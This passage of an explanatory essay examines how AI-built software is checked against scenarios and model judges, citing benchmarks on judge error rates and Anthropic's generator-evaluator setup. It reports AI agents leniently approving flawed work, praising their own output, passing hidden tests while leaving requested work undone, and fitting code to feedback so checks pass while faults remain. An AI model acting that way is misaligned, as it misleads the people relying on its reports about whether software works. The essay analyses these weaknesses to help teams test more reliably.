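Accounts differ on who writes StrongDM's scenarios. According to StrongDM's summary, people define the scenarios the system has to handle. Stanford Law School's commentary first says that people curate the scenarios, but later says that no human wrote the tests. McCarthy shows an interface for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models draft at least some of them and people choose among the drafts. A person choosing among drafts can discard bad ones but may not notice a missing case.

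*WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models leave out when they decide what to test. An AI service built 100 web applications, and people listed what each should do and tested it. Ten models then received the original instruction, wrote their own checklists and tried out the applications. Their checklists covered 60% to 66% of the necessary checks. They covered 76% to 83% of the checks for ordinary functions, but only 40% to 54% of those for logical constraints, such as the rule that two people can't book the same meeting room at the same time.

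The best model found a third of the defects. Some of the misses came from checks that the models wrote but carried out badly, so better scenarios alone wouldn't have caught everything. But the gaps in the checklists show how a shared assumption can persist despite isolation. If neither the generator nor the scenario writer accounts for double bookings, the judge won't test for them.

#### Who built the simulated services?

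A simulated service can repeat the generator's mistake. Suppose a company directory returns 200 employees per request and puts the rest on further pages. The generator overlooks this and writes code that reads only the first page. If the agent that builds the simulated directory also overlooks it, the copy returns everyone at once. A scenario with 500 employees then passes without any mistake by the judge or the scenario's author, but the program would miss 300 of them when it used the real directory.

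According to Willison, Jay Taylor, who created StrongDM's copies, required each one to work with the popular software libraries that other programs use to connect to the real service. This outside reference should expose many errors, because the libraries' developers had to make them work with the real service. But it might not expose the missing pages, since a library that can read several pages will often also accept one long page. Running some of the scenarios against the real service would be a more direct check.

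### What does a satisfaction score of 92% mean?

A satisfaction score counts the judge's approvals, so it includes the judge's errors. Let $s$ be the true share of satisfactory runs, $r$ the false rejection rate and $f$ the false acceptance rate. The share $q$ that the judge approves is

$$q = s(1-r) + (1-s)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{q-f}{1-r-f}$$

provided that the judge is better than chance. Suppose the judge approves 92% of runs, with a false rejection rate of 2% and a false acceptance rate of 50%. The true share is then $0.42/0.48$, or 87.5%. In 2,000 runs, the judge would approve 1,715 of the 1,750 satisfactory ones and 125 of the 250 others. The program fails in 12.5% of runs, not 8%.

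Such a judge also makes improvements look smaller. If the team raised the true share from 87.5% to 95%, the score would rise only from 92% to 95.6%. A program that never worked would still score 50%.

The score can also be too low. With a false acceptance rate of 5% instead of 50%, a score of 92% would mean 93.5% of runs were satisfactory, because false rejections would outnumber false acceptances. A team therefore needs to measure both rates on failures like the ones its own program produces.

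The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. If each of 100 scenarios fails in 8% of its runs, most users who hit a failure will succeed on a second attempt. If eight scenarios fail every time and the rest never do, the score is the same, but users who need one of those eight functions can't get it to work at all. Reporting each scenario's results separately would show the difference.

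#### What repetition can find

Suppose a program passes 60 independent runs. If its failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{60}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 4.9%. If the judge makes no mistakes, the team can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 5%. If the judge overlooks half of the failures at random, that limit rises to about 9.7%.

But a judge's errors may not be random. One judge might miss any given failure half the time, while another always detects half the kinds of failure and never detects the rest. Both have a false acceptance rate of 50%. If a fault appears in every run, the first judge has only a 3% chance of missing it five times in a row. If the second judge can't detect that kind of fault, it will miss it in all 60 runs, and more runs won't help.

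Repeating a run helps reveal intermittent faults, such as an agent sometimes picking the wrong tool. It won't reveal the calendar program's fault if the scenario ends before the clocks change, because every run would rightly pass.

### How often do these judges agree with people?

Operating a program seems to reduce one type of error and increase the other. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, asked three models whether web pages could perform particular tasks, with 502 test cases in all. One model operated the pages and the other two read the code. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply these approximate error rates:

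| Judge | What it did | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Operated the page | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | Read the code | 44% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Read the code | 51% | 7% |

The code readers often approved a feature that didn't work because the relevant code was there. The operating agent sometimes failed to carry out a task and wrongly reported that the page was broken. All three were right about equally often, in 74% to 75% of cases, but a team that wants to stop wrong code would prefer the operating agent's errors. The agents and the code readers were different models, so the method may not fully explain why their errors differed.

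A judge can also take a scenario too literally. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a page was supposed to let users rate a "Demonstration" but called it a "Presentation". The judges rejected the page even though the instructions allowed different wording.

When given the steps in advance, some newer model judges agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), people and models separately operated 18 applications and marked each of 1,401 steps as passed or failed. Pairs of people agreed on 89% to 94% of the steps both had marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the people on 86.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.7%, but GPT-5.2 agreed on only 36.1%. A figure that far below 50% suggests a systematic problem, perhaps in how the model operated the browser, rather than uncertainty about borderline cases.

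Tran and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluate the same applications five times, and the scores changed little. This suggests that random error is small, but a judge that made the same mistake every time would give equally stable scores.

#### People who see the judge's screenshots

In *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), people checked 300 verdicts by a browser agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each run was scored fail, partial or pass, and the agent and the people gave the same score in 87.7% of cases. According to the published counts, the agent passed 17 of the 88 runs that people scored fail or partial (19%), and did not pass 8 of the 212 that people passed (4%).

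The annotators mostly worked from the screenshots and actions that the browser agent had recorded. Where this record was sufficient, they agreed with the judge in 95.0% of cases. In the other 39 cases, they opened the application themselves, and agreement fell to 38.5%. These cases were harder than the rest, so the low figure isn't typical of the judge. But the annotators found navigation errors only in this group, which makes the 95.0% less impressive. If the browser agent clicks the wrong button and the screenshots don't show it, a person who sees only the screenshots will be misled too.

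#### Judging from a recording

Other studies test judges on recordings of agents using existing software. These judges decide whether the agent completed its task, not whether the software is correct, but they interpret the same kind of record. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports false acceptance rates of at least 45% and 22% for two older judges, and 1% to 8% for its own. A false acceptance rate of 50%, as in the satisfaction example, is therefore quite plausible for an untuned judge.

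The judge writes its criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. When a model wrote and applied the criteria in a single step, it tended to tailor them to what the agent had done. This is another way a judge can adopt an author's assumptions, even without seeing the author's conversation. After writing the criteria, the judge selects the most relevant screenshots for each one, so that it doesn't miss a brief error in the middle of a long run.

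It also checks separately for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping basket. A scenario judge needs a similar check, because a scenario seldom lists everything that shouldn't happen.

In *CUA-Universe* (2026), which covers 16 desktop applications, a judge agreed with people on an estimated 97.0% of runs. In *ANCHOR* (2026), which also covers desktop software, a judge agreed with people on 87 runs out of 100. The two papers used different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that one judge is better.

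### Faults that scenarios miss

*GUITestScape* (2026) scores a tester on three steps: reaching the right part of a program, triggering the defect, and detecting it. Agreement between judges and people mainly concerns detection. Nukrai and colleagues excluded dragging, sliders and keyboard navigation from their tests because their browser agent could only click and type. Their tests would therefore miss faults in those controls, however good the judge was.

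Looking at a program without using it misses even more. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build applications from design mock-ups, then tried the individual controls. They found controls that didn't respond in 90.1% of the web applications they audited.

Security flaws are even harder for scenarios to catch, because a program can do everything its users want and also let in an intruder. codecentric's scenario tests a forbidden action, opening an inner page without logging in, but it would pass even if the website checked the login only in the browser and anyone could read the page's data by requesting it directly. For software like StrongDM's, which controls access, such failures may be the most serious. For security, codecentric's advice to review from both inside and outside means automated analysis of the code plus attempts to break in.

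A user also can't see whether the code will be easy to change. In *Building to the Test* (2026), Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library. The agents scored nearly perfectly on hidden browser tests but left the requested library unused. The table worked in the browser, so a judge checking it against a user scenario would have had no reason to object. A reviewer who read the code could have seen that nothing used the library.

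### An evaluator that negotiates with the generator

A separate judge with a browser may not be isolated. In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes a system in which one Claude agent expands a short request into a specification, a second builds the program, and a third clicks through the program and grades it. If a grade falls below a fixed threshold, the second agent gets detailed criticism and tries again.

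The engineer who built the system found that agents tend to praise their own work, and that a separate evaluator was still lenient. In early runs, the evaluator tested superficially, and when it identified real problems, it dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed the instructions. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Even so, the tuned evaluator missed bugs in deeply nested features.

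The evaluator found faults that someone glancing at the screen would miss. In a music program, the recording button switched on and off but captured no sound, and users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music, because Claude can't hear.

Anthropic compared the full system with a single agent on a request for a program that makes video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to input. The full system's game was playable, but the run cost over 20 times as much. The comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed, because each was run only once and the full system also had a planner and a much longer specification.

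In the first version of the system, the generator and the evaluator also agreed on what "done" would mean before each stage. The generator proposed what to build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. This probably prevents misunderstandings, and the evaluator may catch a bad plan early. But a mistaken belief in the proposal, such as the 168-hour week, can also end up in the test.

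### How feedback wears isolation away

A coding agent that never sees the scenario files can still learn some of their content if it receives the results of running them. According to StrongDM's summary, its agents validate the code and iterate until it converges. Willison reports that test agents ran the scenarios constantly while the software was being built.

Suppose the judge of the Berlin calendar reports that the April calls appear at 10:00 instead of 9:00. A good fix would repeat the call at the same local time. But the generator could instead subtract an hour from every call after 29 March. The April scenario would then pass, but every call would appear at 8:00 after the clocks go back on 25 October, because the code would still treat every week as 168 hours long.

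Feedback also gives a wrong program more chances to get past the judge. Suppose the generator can't fix a fault but keeps submitting new versions, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly accepting each one. After ten versions, there is a 65% chance that the judge has accepted at least one. A loop that stops at the first approval therefore tends to select the judge's mistakes, even if the generator isn't trying to exploit them.

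Less detailed feedback reveals less but is also less useful for repairs. A generator given only "The calendar scenario failed" would have no reason to look at April in particular, and might spend hours on the wrong part of the program. Nukrai and colleagues gave their coding agents no test results between requests. This suits a benchmark, but a team that wants working software usually can't leave known faults unfixed.

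A team can instead divide its scenarios into two sets. The generator gets detailed results from the first set while it works, and the judge uses the second only on a version the team considers finished. If the calendar passes an April scenario from the first set but fails a November scenario from the second, the generator has probably fitted its code to the feedback. Once the team sends the November result back for repair, that scenario belongs to the first set, and the team needs a new one for the next version.
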